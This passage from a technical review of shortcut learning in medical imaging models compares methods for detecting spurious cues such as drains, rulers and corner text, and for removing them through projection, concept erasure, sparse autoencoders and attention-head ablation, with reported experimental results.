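where *R*² measures how well the position along a direction predicts the cue, *V* is how much the activations vary along it, and γ sets the weight on variance. At γ = 0 this gives Fisher's discriminant, at γ = 1 the difference of means, and at very large γ the direction of greatest variance regardless of the cue. Accuracy rose quickly from γ = 0, stayed high between 1 and 2, and then fell. The difference of means is therefore one good choice among several, with the advantage that it needs no tuning. The explanation Fel and colleagues offer is that a model tends to use directions along which its activations vary a lot, so that is where a penalty has to act.

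This is strong evidence, but only for one bird benchmark with a fixed encoder. Pahde and colleagues recommend the same split for medical images, with classifier-based CAVs for finding affected images and pattern-based CAVs for editing.

The difference of means captures everything that differs on average between the two sets of images, not only the cue. In the thousand radiographs described earlier, 90% of the images with a drain showed a collapsed lung, compared with 10% of those without one. If the shifts that the drain and the collapsed lung cause in the model's activations simply add up, the difference of means is the drain's shift plus 0.8 times the collapsed lung's shift. Editing along this direction would then also remove much of the evidence for a collapsed lung.

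The solution is to balance the images by diagnosis before averaging them. For chest drains, Fel and colleagues used 600 radiographs, 150 for each combination of drain and collapsed lung. If drains and collapsed lungs always occur together in the training set, images for two of those combinations have to come from elsewhere. One direction may also be too few. When they estimated the drain from matched pairs of images, a set of eight directions worked better than one, perhaps because drains differ in side, course and position.

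### Does the model rely on the cue?

A concept activation vector (CAV) that separates images with a drain from images without one shows that the model encodes the drain, but not that its predictions rely on the drain. A common test of reliance, called TCAV, measures the share of images containing the cue for which a small step along the CAV would raise the model's score. A share of 0.5 indicates no consistent effect, and a share near 0 or 1 indicates reliance. TCAV ignores the size of each change, so a tiny effect on every image counts as much as a large one. Errors in the CAV also affect the result.

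Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, criticise probes and CAVs for examining one concept at a time, because many features of hospital data are correlated. If melanoma images often contain a ruler, a researcher who tests only for rulers can mistake the model's response to melanoma for a response to rulers.

The ICON method analyses all the labelled concepts and the diagnosis together, and measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one accounts for. It uses partial least squares, which first finds a weighted mix of labels and a weighted mix of activation entries that vary together as strongly as possible, then subtracts what that pair explains and finds the next pair. ICON stops when a new pair would add less than 1% to what the labels and activations share.

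ICON then divides the variation explained by each pair among the individual labels. It starts with the label that has the largest weight in the mix and credits each later label only with the additional variation it explains. Suppose the melanoma label alone explains 40% of the variation and the ruler label alone explains 30%, but adding rulers after melanoma explains only 1% more. ICON then assigns 40% to melanoma and 1% to rulers. It reports the unexplained variation as a separate share, so the shares at each layer add up to 100%.

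ICON assigns shared variation to the strongest label, a convention Rane and colleagues chose in order to avoid false alarms. As a result, it can understate a weaker cue that the model uses. ICON also needs images in which the cue and the disease sometimes occur apart. If the drain and disease labels are identical throughout the audit, no division of the variation can show whether the model uses the drain or the disease.

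#### The skin-cancer test

To test ICON, Rane and colleagues removed all images with a natural microscope ring from the ISIC 2019 skin dataset and trained a network on the rest. They then inserted artificial rings into 10% to 90% of the melanoma images used for the audit. The ring and melanoma were correlated in the audit data, at up to 0.94, but the model could not have learned the association during training.

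In all nine audits, ICON attributed less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers to the ring. The share attributed by the linear probe rose with the correlation and reached 12%, about twice what the ring would get if all 18 labels scored equally. Scores based on CAVs stayed high and varied erratically, even when the CAV was a difference of means. A direction that works well for editing may therefore still be a poor test of whether the model relies on the shortcut.

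ICON also detected a shortcut when one was present. Across ten models trained with the ring in 0% to 90% of melanoma images, the ring's share at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. In the model trained with the most rings, only 7 percentage points of accuracy depended on them, so the share does not measure harm.

The test relies on the assumption that a model cannot use an object absent from its training images. In Nauta and colleagues' experiment, pasted coloured patches disturbed even a classifier trained without them, which gives some reason to doubt this. Pasting the ring into test images and recording how the clean model's scores change would check the assumption directly.

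Both the clean model and one trained with the ring in 40% of melanoma images encoded the ring in their early layers. The encoding faded out about four layers before the output in the clean model but persisted to the end in the other. A developer who probed only an early layer would have found the ring in both models and could not have told which one used it.

#### Brain scans and the number of images needed

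Rane and colleagues also tried ICON on two brain-scan models whose shortcuts nobody knew in advance. One model distinguished people who binge drink at least weekly from people who said they never do, with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. ICON attributed the model's output mainly to the person's sex, while a probe also pointed to several health-related variables. When the researchers retrained the model on data balanced by sex, accuracy dropped to 53.3%, which supports ICON's attribution.

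The other model estimated a person's age from the scan, with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the variation in the model's output to age and under 1% to all the other labelled concepts combined. The probe ranked employment status, sex and household income highly, possibly only because they correlate with age. A separate statistical test found that the model's output depended on three concepts beyond age, the same three that ICON ranked highest after age. The 30 labelled concepts did not explain the remaining 22% of the variation, so the model could still be using a shortcut that nobody labelled.

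ICON's estimates are far from exact. In simulated images with known answers, its error at the layer before the output was 0.22 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1, against 0.39 for the best alternative. At the output, a standard regression method did slightly better than ICON. In these simulations, ICON's accuracy levelled off at about 250 labelled images, compared with about 5,000 for its closest competitor.

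For rare cues, a set of 250 images may be hard to assemble because enough of them must contain the cue. Of the 25,331 images in the ISIC 2019 dataset, only 184 have a labelled sticking plaster and 260 have a labelled ruler. ICON detects only linear relationships and observes the model without intervening on it, so Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its findings with a targeted test.

### Auditing embeddings with many detectors

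Sometimes a developer can't access a model's inner layers, only its embedding, the final list of numbers it produces for each image. Several foundation models provide only embeddings. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *SHORTKIT-ML*, collect more than 20 detection methods in one software package and count how many flag a shortcut. They evaluate the 13 methods that need only embeddings and labels.

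Requiring detectors to agree was necessary because some of them are unreliable. In an experiment with artificial embeddings, three of the 12 detectors always raised an alarm even when there was no shortcut. Requiring at least seven to agree eliminated the false alarms but also made the audit insensitive to weak signals. Four detectors never raised an alarm on the artificial data, so at most eight could agree, and a weak shortcut triggered only five.

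On real chest radiographs from CheXpert, a large public dataset, six to eight of the 13 detectors flagged the patient's sex, depending on the foundation model. Without the three detectors that always raise an alarm, the count was three to five out of ten. On MIMIC-CXR, another large collection, it was two or three out of ten. The same detectors flagged both age and race in every model, which Cajas and colleagues attribute to thresholds that hide real differences between the two.

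These results concern what the embedding encodes. The diagnosis comes from a classifier trained on the embedding afterwards, and an audit of the embedding alone cannot measure whether that classifier relies on the patient's sex.

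## Does projecting out the shortcut's direction remove it?

Once a developer has estimated a shortcut direction, the most direct edit is a projection. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* introduced a version called Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC), which adds one step after a chosen layer:

*a*′ = *a* − *v*(*v*·(*a* − *m*))

Here *a* is the image's activation, *v* is the shortcut direction scaled to length 1, and *m* is the average activation of clean images (those without the cue). *v*·(*a* − *m*) is how far the image is from *m* along *v*. Subtracting that much of *v* from *a* moves every image to the same position along *v* and changes nothing at right angles to it. The later layers then run as before.

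P-ClArC needs no training in the simplest case, where the cue appears in only one class. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain that other distributions of the cue may require some fine-tuning after the edit. The developer should update only the layers after the projection, because retrained earlier layers may start to represent the cue along a new direction, which the edit doesn't remove.

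The method assumes that the model encodes everything else at right angles to *v*, which *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* calls a strong assumption. If the assumption holds, clean images already have almost the same position along *v*, and the edit hardly changes them.

### A marker and a disease in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two entries, *x* and *y*, and the model diagnoses a disease when 0.8*x* + 0.6*y* is above 3. A hospital's marker raises *x*, so the shortcut direction is the *x*-axis. Clean images have an average *x* of 1.5.

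| Patient | (*x*, *y*) | Original score | Score with *x* set to 0 | Score with *x* reset to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, marker | (5, 0) | 4.0, false alarm | 0, correct | 1.2, correct |
| Clear disease, no marker | (3, 4) | 4.8, correct | 2.4, missed | 3.6, correct |
| Faint disease, no marker | (3, 2) | 3.6, correct | 1.2, missed | 2.4, missed |

Setting *x* to 0 corrects the false alarm but lowers the scores of both patients with the disease by 2.4 points, so the model now misses them. P-ClArC instead resets *x* to the clean average, which lowers their scores by only 1.2 points. This keeps the clear case above the threshold, but the model still misses the faint one.

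Without a marker, both patients with the disease have an *x* of 3, twice the clean average, so *x* evidently responds to the disease too. Erasing the marker's influence also erases this evidence of the disease. Researchers call this loss of medically valid information collateral damage.

After the reset, the score is 0.6*y* + 1.2 for everyone, so choosing *m* works like choosing a threshold. A reference value one unit higher would add 0.8 to every score. The model would then detect the faint case, but healthy patients with a slightly raised *y* would also move towards a false alarm. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* mentions one alternative: averaging clean and marked images together to move the decision boundary closer to the middle between the classes.

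### How far real directions overlap

In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) tested the right-angle assumption on a network trained on the ISIC 2019 skin images. They superimposed the reflection of a bright lamp on clean photographs and estimated the reflection's direction from the pairs of photographs with and without it. The clean photographs also varied along this direction. Some of those furthest along it showed pale skin or white patches, which may well matter for the diagnosis. The directions for reflections, sticking plasters and skin markings also overlapped with the average directions of the diagnoses.

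The same pairs roughly indicate how much of the cue a single direction captures. Bareeva and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the estimated direction and the actual shift in each pair, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The average was 0.62 for the pattern-based direction (the difference of means, for a yes-or-no label) and 0.34 for a linear classifier's weights. When they estimated the pattern-based direction from existing images instead of matched pairs, as most developers would have to, the average was 0.47.

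Projecting out a direction whose cosine similarity with the shift is 0.62 leaves √(1 − 0.62²), or about 78%, of the shift's length. Not all of this remainder is the cue, since a reflection also hides some of the skin beneath it, and the model's output may not respond to the whole remainder. Still, it isn't safe to assume that one projection returns an image to its unmarked state.

Projecting out even a perfectly estimated direction could cause harm in a model that distinguishes several diseases. Delzer and Bender point out that a feature can be a shortcut for one diagnosis and a valid sign of another. P-ClArC applies the same projection to every image, so it cannot remove the feature for one diagnosis and keep it for the other.

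### Guarantees against linear classifiers

The cue may still be detectable after a projection, depending on which direction the developer removes. The clearest answers come from work on language models, where researchers often tried to remove a person's gender from the representation of a text.

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The developer trains a linear classifier to detect the cue and projects out its weight direction *w*, scaled to length 1, by replacing *a* with *a* − *w*(*w*·*a*). A new classifier, trained on the edited activations, usually still detects the cue better than chance, because several directions can each carry part of the information. The developer therefore projects out the new classifier's direction as well and repeats this until linear classifiers fail. The finished edit is the product of all the projections:

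*a*′ = *P*ₖ … *P*₂*P*₁*a*, where each *P*ᵢ = *I* − *w*ᵢ*w*ᵢᵀ and *I* leaves an activation unchanged

Repeating the projection can also erase information unrelated to the shortcut, as in the toy layer from earlier. A drain shifted the activation by (0, 3, 4), and the best linear detector was (0, 3, 0.25), because the third entry also varied with the patient's build. After the developer projects out that detector's direction, a drain still shifts the activation by about (0, −0.3, 3.7), which is three quarters of the original length. A second classifier would detect this shift, and projecting out its direction as well would leave only the first entry, erasing all the information about the patient's build.

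Another drawback of INLP is that every projection shortens the activations, and enough projections would shrink an activation to zero, as *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes.

Projecting out the difference of means avoids the repetition. In the toy layer, that direction is (0, 3, 4), so a single projection removes the drain's whole shift. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared the two approaches on gender in word representations. One projection along the difference of means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it better preserved which words lay close together. INLP did better on one test of gender associations.

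*LEACE* (2023) shows why the difference of means is enough. It proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess at detecting the cue exactly when the average activation is the same with and without it. The proof covers every convex loss, a family of error measures that includes the usual ones for training classifiers. For such a loss, a linear classifier's average error on a group is at least as large as its error at the group's average activation. If both groups have the same average, always guessing the classifier's output at that average does at least as well as the classifier itself. P-ClArC meets this condition if *v* is the difference of means for the population in question, but generally not if *v* comes from a classifier's weights.

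Many edits make the averages equal. The method that *LEACE* introduces, least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance:

*a*′ = *a* − *W*⁺*PW*(*a* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the average activation of all images. The matrix *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* picks out the part that correlates with the cue, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling. For a yes-or-no cue, and activations that vary in every direction, the formula simplifies to

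*a*′ = *a* − *d* × [*d*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*a* − *μ*)] / [*d*ᵀΣ⁻¹*d*]

where *d* is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. LEACE therefore uses the best linear detector, Σ⁻¹*d*, to estimate how much of the cue is present, and then subtracts that amount along *d*.

In the toy layer, this protects the information about the patient's build. Suppose a patient has no drain but has a build that raises the third entry by 4, a change of (0, 0, 4). Projecting out (0, 3, 4) removes the part of this change that lies along the drain's direction, which leaves roughly (0, −1.9, 1.4). LEACE leaves (0, −0.3, 3.6), which is much closer to the original change. Both edits completely remove the shift caused by an actual drain.

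#### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. The layers after an edit are usually non-linear and may pick up traces of the cue that no linear classifier can use. The guarantee also doesn't cover every use of a linear score. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that such a score can still rank images by the cue when its average is the same for images with and without the cue. For example, suppose a weighted sum of the activation is 0 for every image without the cue, while for images with the cue it is 1 in three quarters of cases and −3 in the rest. Both groups average 0, but the sum detects the cue with an AUROC of 0.75.

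Equal averages can also prevent any weighted sum of the activation from giving a perfect score, meaning 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise. In the thousand radiographs described earlier, a perfect score would average 0.9 for images with a drain and 0.1 for those without. After LEACE is fitted to these images, every weighted sum has the same average in both groups, so none can match the perfect score. LEACE makes the smallest possible change to the activations, but it doesn't account for how that change affects the diagnosis.

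Delzer and Bender recommend estimating the direction from images that all have the same diagnosis, instead of balancing the images by diagnosis. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly distinguishes erasure across all patients from a constraint that applies separately within each diagnosis. It also describes SPLINCE, an eraser that preserves the covariance between the activations and the diagnosis. This should reduce the damage, but SPLINCE still makes the overall averages equal, so a perfect linear score for the thousand radiographs would still be impossible.

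### Editing only the images with the cue

In the two-dimensional example, most collateral damage falls on patients without the marker, whose images needed no correction. Bareeva and colleagues therefore propose a reactive variant of P-ClArC. The model first processes the image without projection. If the image meets a condition, the later layers run again on the projected activation. Otherwise, the model keeps its original output.

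They tested two conditions for applying the correction, separately and together. The first is that a detector finds the cue in the image, and the second is that the model predicts a diagnosis associated with the cue, such as an ordinary mole when the cue is a sticking plaster. The correction could also depend on a heat map showing that the model uses the cue, or on a doctor's request.

With a perfect detector, the reactive variant gets all three patients in the example right, since it edits only the healthy patient's image. But if the detector responds only when *x* is above 4, a healthy patient's image with a faint marker at (3.9, 0) still scores 3.12, which is a false alarm. The edit also doesn't help patients who have both the marker and a faint disease. The score of an image at (5, 2) drops from 5.2 to 2.4 after the edit, so the model misses the disease.

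Bareeva and colleagues compared the variants on three convolutional networks trained on ISIC 2019. They suppressed three naturally occurring cues together: sticking plasters, skin markings and reflections. Each cell below gives the accuracy on clean images, followed by the accuracy on a test set in which every image has an added reflection.

| Images edited | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
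| None | 0.833 / 0.501 | 0.795 / 0.201 | 0.853 / 0.579 |
| All | 0.610 / 0.451 | 0.638 / 0.568 | 0.515 / 0.517 |
| Those with a detected cue | 0.830 / 0.462 | 0.792 / 0.276 | 0.835 / 0.598 |
| Those with an associated diagnosis | 0.833 / 0.595 | 0.782 / 0.477 | 0.786 / 0.657 |
| Those meeting both conditions | 0.830 / 0.503 | 0.792 / 0.274 | 0.844 / 0.630 |

Editing every image lowered clean accuracy by 16 to 34 percentage points. The worst case was EfficientNet-B0, and its accuracy of 0.515 may overstate its performance. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and here appears to be an average over the eight diagnoses, fell from 0.82 to 0.085. A model that gave every patient the same diagnosis would score about the same on both measures if that diagnosis were correct for half of them.

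The reactive variants restored most or all of the clean accuracy but corrected the shortcut less consistently. For VGG16, editing every image raised accuracy on the images with reflections from 0.201 to 0.568, while editing only those with a detected cue raised it to 0.276. Bareeva and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to detectors that missed the cue. For ResNet18, editing every image lowered accuracy even on the images with reflections. The diagnosis condition improved accuracy on these images for all three networks, perhaps because it can respond to the error that the cue causes even when the detectors miss the cue.

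The damage can also grow with the number of cues. In artificial pictures of ten kinds of birds, Bareeva and colleagues added ten background objects that appeared with only one kind. They projected out all ten directions at once, using

*a*′ = *a* − *V*(*V*ᵀ*V*)⁻¹*V*ᵀ(*a* − *m*)

where the columns of *V* are the directions. VGG16's accuracy on clean pictures fell from 0.918 to 0.046, which is below the 0.1 that guessing would give if every kind were equally common. With the reactive variants it stayed between 0.876 and 0.918. A hospital model that needs edits for a ruler, a plaster, ink and several scanners could face a similar problem.

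### A test on skin, endoscopy and chest images

Pahde and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on medical images. They reused three cues from their detection experiments: the black ring in 20% of melanoma images, the timestamp in 10% of endoscopy images showing disease, and extra brightness in 10% of chest radiographs showing an enlarged heart. The skin task had eight diagnoses and the other two had two each. They trained a ResNet50 on each dataset, then measured its accuracy on clean test images and again with the cue inserted into test images of every class.

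The table gives accuracy for the original networks and four corrections. Two of these retrain the network with a penalty. RRR penalises attention to the shortcut's pixels, and RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity along the shortcut's direction. RRR has no result for chest images because the shortcut there is extra brightness, which has no outline.

| Correction | Skin, clean | Skin, ring | Endoscopy, clean | Endoscopy, timestamp | Chest, clean | Chest, brightened |
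|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| RRR | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.82 | – | – |
| RR-ClArC | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| P-ClArC | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

After initial training, all three networks relied heavily on the cue. The skin network misclassified other lesions as melanoma 2% of the time in clean images, but 85% of the time in images with a ring. P-ClArC recovered most of the lost accuracy for endoscopy and chest images, but only about half for skin images.

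Plain P-ClArC also worsened results on clean images. For endoscopy, accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.83, or about 150 more errors in a test set of roughly 1,070 images. The reactive variant kept the original 0.97 and was just as accurate as plain P-ClArC on images with the timestamp. It gave similar benefits for skin and chest images, so editing every image had no advantage in this experiment.

After plain P-ClArC, the endoscopy network was more accurate with the timestamp (0.92) than without it (0.83). If the timestamp shifted activations only along *v*, the projection would give both versions of an image the same activation and therefore the same diagnosis. The difference in accuracy means the timestamp still affects the output through other directions. The remaining difference is larger for skin images, where accuracy fell from 0.82 without the ring to 0.59 with it.

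Pahde and colleagues also measured sensitivity to the cue by the share of the heat map that falls on the cue and by the distance of the TCAV score from 0.5. This distance ranges from 0 (no consistent effect) to 0.5.

| Correction | Heat map on ring | Heat map on timestamp | TCAV, skin | TCAV, endoscopy | TCAV, chest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| RRR | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.30 | – |
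| RR-ClArC | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| P-ClArC | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

These measures don't always agree with the accuracies. On brightened chest images, P-ClArC raised accuracy from 0.44 to 0.76, but the TCAV measure fell only from 0.33 to 0.30, possibly because of where it was taken. A step along *v* before the projection cannot affect the output, so the measured sensitivity presumably comes from the layers after the projection, which the edit leaves unchanged. Accuracy with the cue inserted is the better guide here because it measures how the complete edited model performs.

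#### Inserted cues and other networks

The researchers inserted all three cues themselves, which made the test easier than removing a real shortcut. The cues had no medical connection to the disease, so an ideal edit could remove them without losing any real sign of it. At least 80% of the images in each affected class had no cue, so the networks had to learn other signs of the disease as well. The cues were also easy to detect, which helps an edit that depends on detecting them. In ResNet50, linear classifiers separated images with a cue from those without one with an AUROC of at least 0.98 at every layer tested. A chest drain varies in shape and position and often accompanies the disease, so the same edit may work less well on it.

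Results also depended on the network. In VGG16, an older convolutional design, plain P-ClArC halved accuracy on clean skin images, from 0.85 to 0.42, while the reactive variant kept it at 0.84. Both raised accuracy on images with the ring from 0.25 to just under 0.60. Pahde and colleagues suggest that one reason for the limited recovery is that an edit without training can stop the model from using the ring but can't teach it a better way to recognise melanoma.

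Projection worked best on the heart tracings with static noise. When Pahde and colleagues added the noise to all the test recordings, the original network wrongly diagnosed a thickened heart muscle in 43% of patients who didn't have one. Both versions of P-ClArC reduced this to 2%, compared with 9% for RR-ClArC, and accuracy on clean recordings stayed at 0.96.

Projection barely helped in vision transformers. Accuracy with the cue inserted rose from 0.27 to 0.30 for skin images, from 0.42 to 0.43 for endoscopy and from 0.25 to 0.32 for chest images. Yet for endoscopy, the measured sensitivity along the shortcut direction fell from 0.45 to 0.04. A developer who checked only that sensitivity would have concluded that the edit had worked, although the timestamp misled the model almost as often as before.

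## Can single features or attention heads be switched off instead?

A projection edits every image, including images without the cue. Switching off a component could be more selective. A component that responds only to the cue is already at zero on all other images, so removing it changes nothing there. However, such components are hard to find.

### Why one neuron responds to several things

The usual explanation is superposition, which *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) describes and tests. A layer with eight neurons has room for only eight directions at right angles to each other, but for many more that are almost at right angles. If the features these directions stand for rarely occur together, they seldom interfere, and packing them in improves the model. Each feature then spreads over several neurons, and each neuron responds to several features. When Bal trained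 a tiny model to compress 32 features into eight numbers, it represented 22 of them well and dropped the ten that mattered least to its training error.

Different findings can share neurons in medical encoders too. *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders* (2026) looked for 18 findings in an encoder that represents each chest CT scan as 1,152 numbers. On average, the ten most informative numbers for a finding detected it as well as all 1,152 did, with an AUROC of 0.798 against 0.793. But related findings, such as calcification and heart abnormalities, shared some of their numbers, so one could not be switched off without affecting the other.

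### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this packing. It first encodes an activation *a* as a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, then decodes the list back into an approximate activation *â*:

*f* = max(0, *Ea* + *b*)

*â* = *Df* + *c*

Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to minimise the average of

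‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in *f*)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes every active feature so that the SAE learns to represent each image with only a few. To switch off a feature, a developer encodes the activation, sets that feature's strength to zero, decodes the result and passes it to the later layers.

In the toy layer from earlier, a chest drain shifts the activation (2, 1, 4) by (0, 3, 4), and a heavy build raises the third entry by 4, so a heavily built patient with a drain has the activation (2, 4, 12). Suppose the SAE has learned one feature for drains and another for build. It splits this activation into (2, 1, 4), plus 5 units of the drain direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), plus 4 units of the build direction (0, 0, 1). Zeroing the drain feature gives (2, 1, 8), which keeps all the information about build, whereas projecting out the drain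 direction would remove some of it.

However, the training objective doesn't guarantee that the SAE learns a separate drain feature. The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. In Bal's toy model, correcting for this raised the strengths by 22.5%. If the SAE's estimate is 4 units of drain when the true amount is 5, subtracting the estimate from the original activation leaves a fifth of the drain's shift in place. A common alternative, the TopK SAE, avoids the penalty by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features.

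Decoding also loses some information. In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) trained an SAE with 16,384 features on a mammography model's 2,048-entry activations. Replacing the activations with their reconstructions lowered AUROC by less than 2%. The loss can be larger when only a few features are kept. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), ten features recovered 87.8% of the original performance.

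An experiment therefore has to separate the effect of switching off a feature from that of the reconstruction. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this with two controls. One passes the activations through the SAE without switching anything off, and the other switches off a random feature.

### Muting coloured patches in a skin model

The most relevant medical test is in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026). It used ISIC skin images in which half of the benign lesions, but only 0.5% of the malignant ones, had a coloured patch beside them. The worst-performing group was malignant lesions with a patch.

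They trained an SAE on the activations just before the final classifier and measured the correlation between each feature's strength and the presence of a patch. They then muted the 1% of features with the highest correlations and left the classifier unchanged. For comparison, they retrained only the last layer on the same labelled images, which came in equal numbers from the four groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

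| Network and method | No correction | 25 labels per group | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, muting | 33.5 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| ResNet50, last-layer retraining | 33.5 | 20.6 | 30.3 | 58.4 | 73.0 |
| AlexNet, muting | 38.6 | 52.8 | 54.1 | 56.5 | 58.9 |
| AlexNet, last-layer retraining | 38.6 | 47.0 | 52.2 | 58.4 | 66.1 |

With 25 labeled images per group, muting more than doubled ResNet50's worst-group accuracy and raised average accuracy across the groups from 71.6% to 83.0%. Retraining on the same 100 images left worst-group accuracy lower than it was with no correction, presumably because so few images are not enough to determine a whole layer of weights.

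Retraining caught up with muting as the number of labels grew, and on AlexNet it overtook muting at 100 labels per group. Muting needs labels only to rank the features, and on ResNet50, 25 per group were enough for that. Beyond that, its accuracy depends on how cleanly the SAE separates patches from lesions and on the classifier's original weights, which muting leaves unchanged. Retraining can improve how the classifier uses the signs of disease, so it continues to benefit from more labels. Muting therefore looks most useful when labels are scarce and the network represents the cue separately, as ResNet50, but not AlexNet, apparently does for patches.

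The test set had only 100 images per group, so a worst-group accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about four percentage points. The difference between 74.8% and 73.0% amounts to fewer than two images. The seven-point gap on AlexNet at 200 labels is not decisive on its own either, but retraining also beat muting on AlexNet at every label count on the Waterbirds benchmark.

Muting has another advantage when the cue and the disease almost always go together. Ahsan and colleagues repeated the experiment with labels for benign lesions only, with and without patches. ResNet50 still reached 74.3% with 25 images in each group. A developer could run this version without finding any malignant lesions with patches, but would still need some to test the result.

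Muting the patch features may not have caused the whole improvement. The results table has no row for reconstruction without muting and none for muting random features. On Waterbirds, ResNet50's accuracy rose sharply as the first features were muted, then stayed level until more than 70% of the features were muted. The early rise suggests that the top-ranked features mattered. The plateau is poor evidence that the method picks out the cue precisely, because it suggests that the classifier needs few of the other features.

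Correlation may also be the wrong way to choose features. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared it with a gradient method, which multiplies the planned change in the activation by the output's sensitivity to that change. In language models, the gradient correctly predicted whether switching off a feature would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases where there was an effect, while a linear probe did so in only 17% to 35%. In one example, switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the output, while switching off the 23rd raised the probability of the correct answer from 0.349 to 0.403. Ranking by gradient might improve the AlexNet results, but it would need testing on images.

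### A head that attends to corner text

In a vision transformer, the natural component to switch off is an attention head. A transformer cuts the image into patches, and each head controls how much information from each patch goes into the model's summary of the image. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) searched the 144 heads of a standard transformer for one that concentrates on a small area. On a radiograph with lettering in the top-left corner, one head placed 34.6% of its attention on a single patch in that corner, while no other head placed more than 12.4% on any one patch.

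The head attended more to the corner than to the lungs in 123 of 200 chest radiographs (62%). To check whether the text was responsible, Muhumuza and Kalenzi painted over the corner with realistic surrounding texture. In those 123 images, the head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average, while in the other 77 it hardly changed.

They then switched the head off in a classifier fine-tuned on chest radiographs. The predicted diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the images where the head favoured the corner and in 5.2% of the others. How far the classifier's confidence shifted did not differ significantly between the two groups (*p* = 0.340). A second classifier gave a similar result. Switching off two more heads changed 9.8% and 11.7% of diagnoses, respectively (*p* = 0.532).

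Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the text signal is spread over many components, so the rest compensate when heads are removed. They say the experiment with three heads rules out a weak signal. A simpler explanation is that the classifiers never relied on the text. Painting over the text changed where a head attends, but they do not report whether it changed a diagnosis. That head also came from a model pretrained on ordinary photographs, not from either classifier. One of the classifiers was trained on CheXpert, while the 200 test images came from a COVID-19 collection whose text may not predict anything in CheXpert.

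The experiment with three heads adds little, because Muhumuza and Kalenzi chose the two extra heads for their narrowly focused attention and did not show that these heads respond to text. When they fine-tuned a model themselves, the original head still favoured the corner in 121 of the 123 images. This makes it plausible that the head still favours the corner in the classifiers too, but it is not evidence that the diagnosis depends on the head.

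The painted images could settle the question. If the classifiers give the same scores with and without the text, they don't rely on it, and there is nothing to switch off. If the scores change but switching off the heads has no effect, other parts of the classifiers must carry the signal.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, switched off attention heads in CLIP models, which are trained to match images with captions and can be misled by words written on an image. On one melanoma dataset, pasting in misleading text lowered a CLIP-based skin model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, which showed that the model relied on the text. The team ranked the heads by how strongly each attended to text, then switched them off one by one, keeping a head off only if this improved accuracy on images with text. They stopped before accuracy on clean images fell by one percentage point. Accuracy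 on the melanoma dataset was then 81.4% with the misleading text and 84.4% without it.

Recovery was less complete on other skin datasets. On one dataset with several diagnoses, accuracy on images with pasted text rose only from 19.5% to 24.4%, compared with 35.7% for the original model on clean images. The pasted text is also an attack that misleads CLIP through the meaning of the words, whereas a shortcut comes from a pattern in the hospital's data.

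Even so, the number of heads gives some support to Muhumuza and Kalenzi's explanation. In general-purpose CLIP models, Hufe and colleagues switched off 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and 29 of 288 in the next size up. One or three heads might be too few even in a classifier that does rely on text. A more recent method, from *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), finds such heads without labels. It improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% and lowered general accuracy by up to 1%.

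Choosing heads by what they attend to can also pick the wrong ones. In *Debiasing CLIP* (2025), some components encoded the background of a bird photograph, while others encoded the background's association with the type of bird, and only the association needs to be removed. For a cue as easy to find as text, editing the image may work better. Hufe and colleagues tested five sizes of CLIP on everyday photographs, and at every size, detecting and blurring the text worked better than switching off heads.

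### Deleting a named concept

A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for concepts that people can understand, such as "beak" or "forest", and then combines the scores into a prediction, usually with a weighted sum. Switching off a shortcut seems easy in such a model, because an expert can read the list of concepts and delete any that should not affect the prediction.

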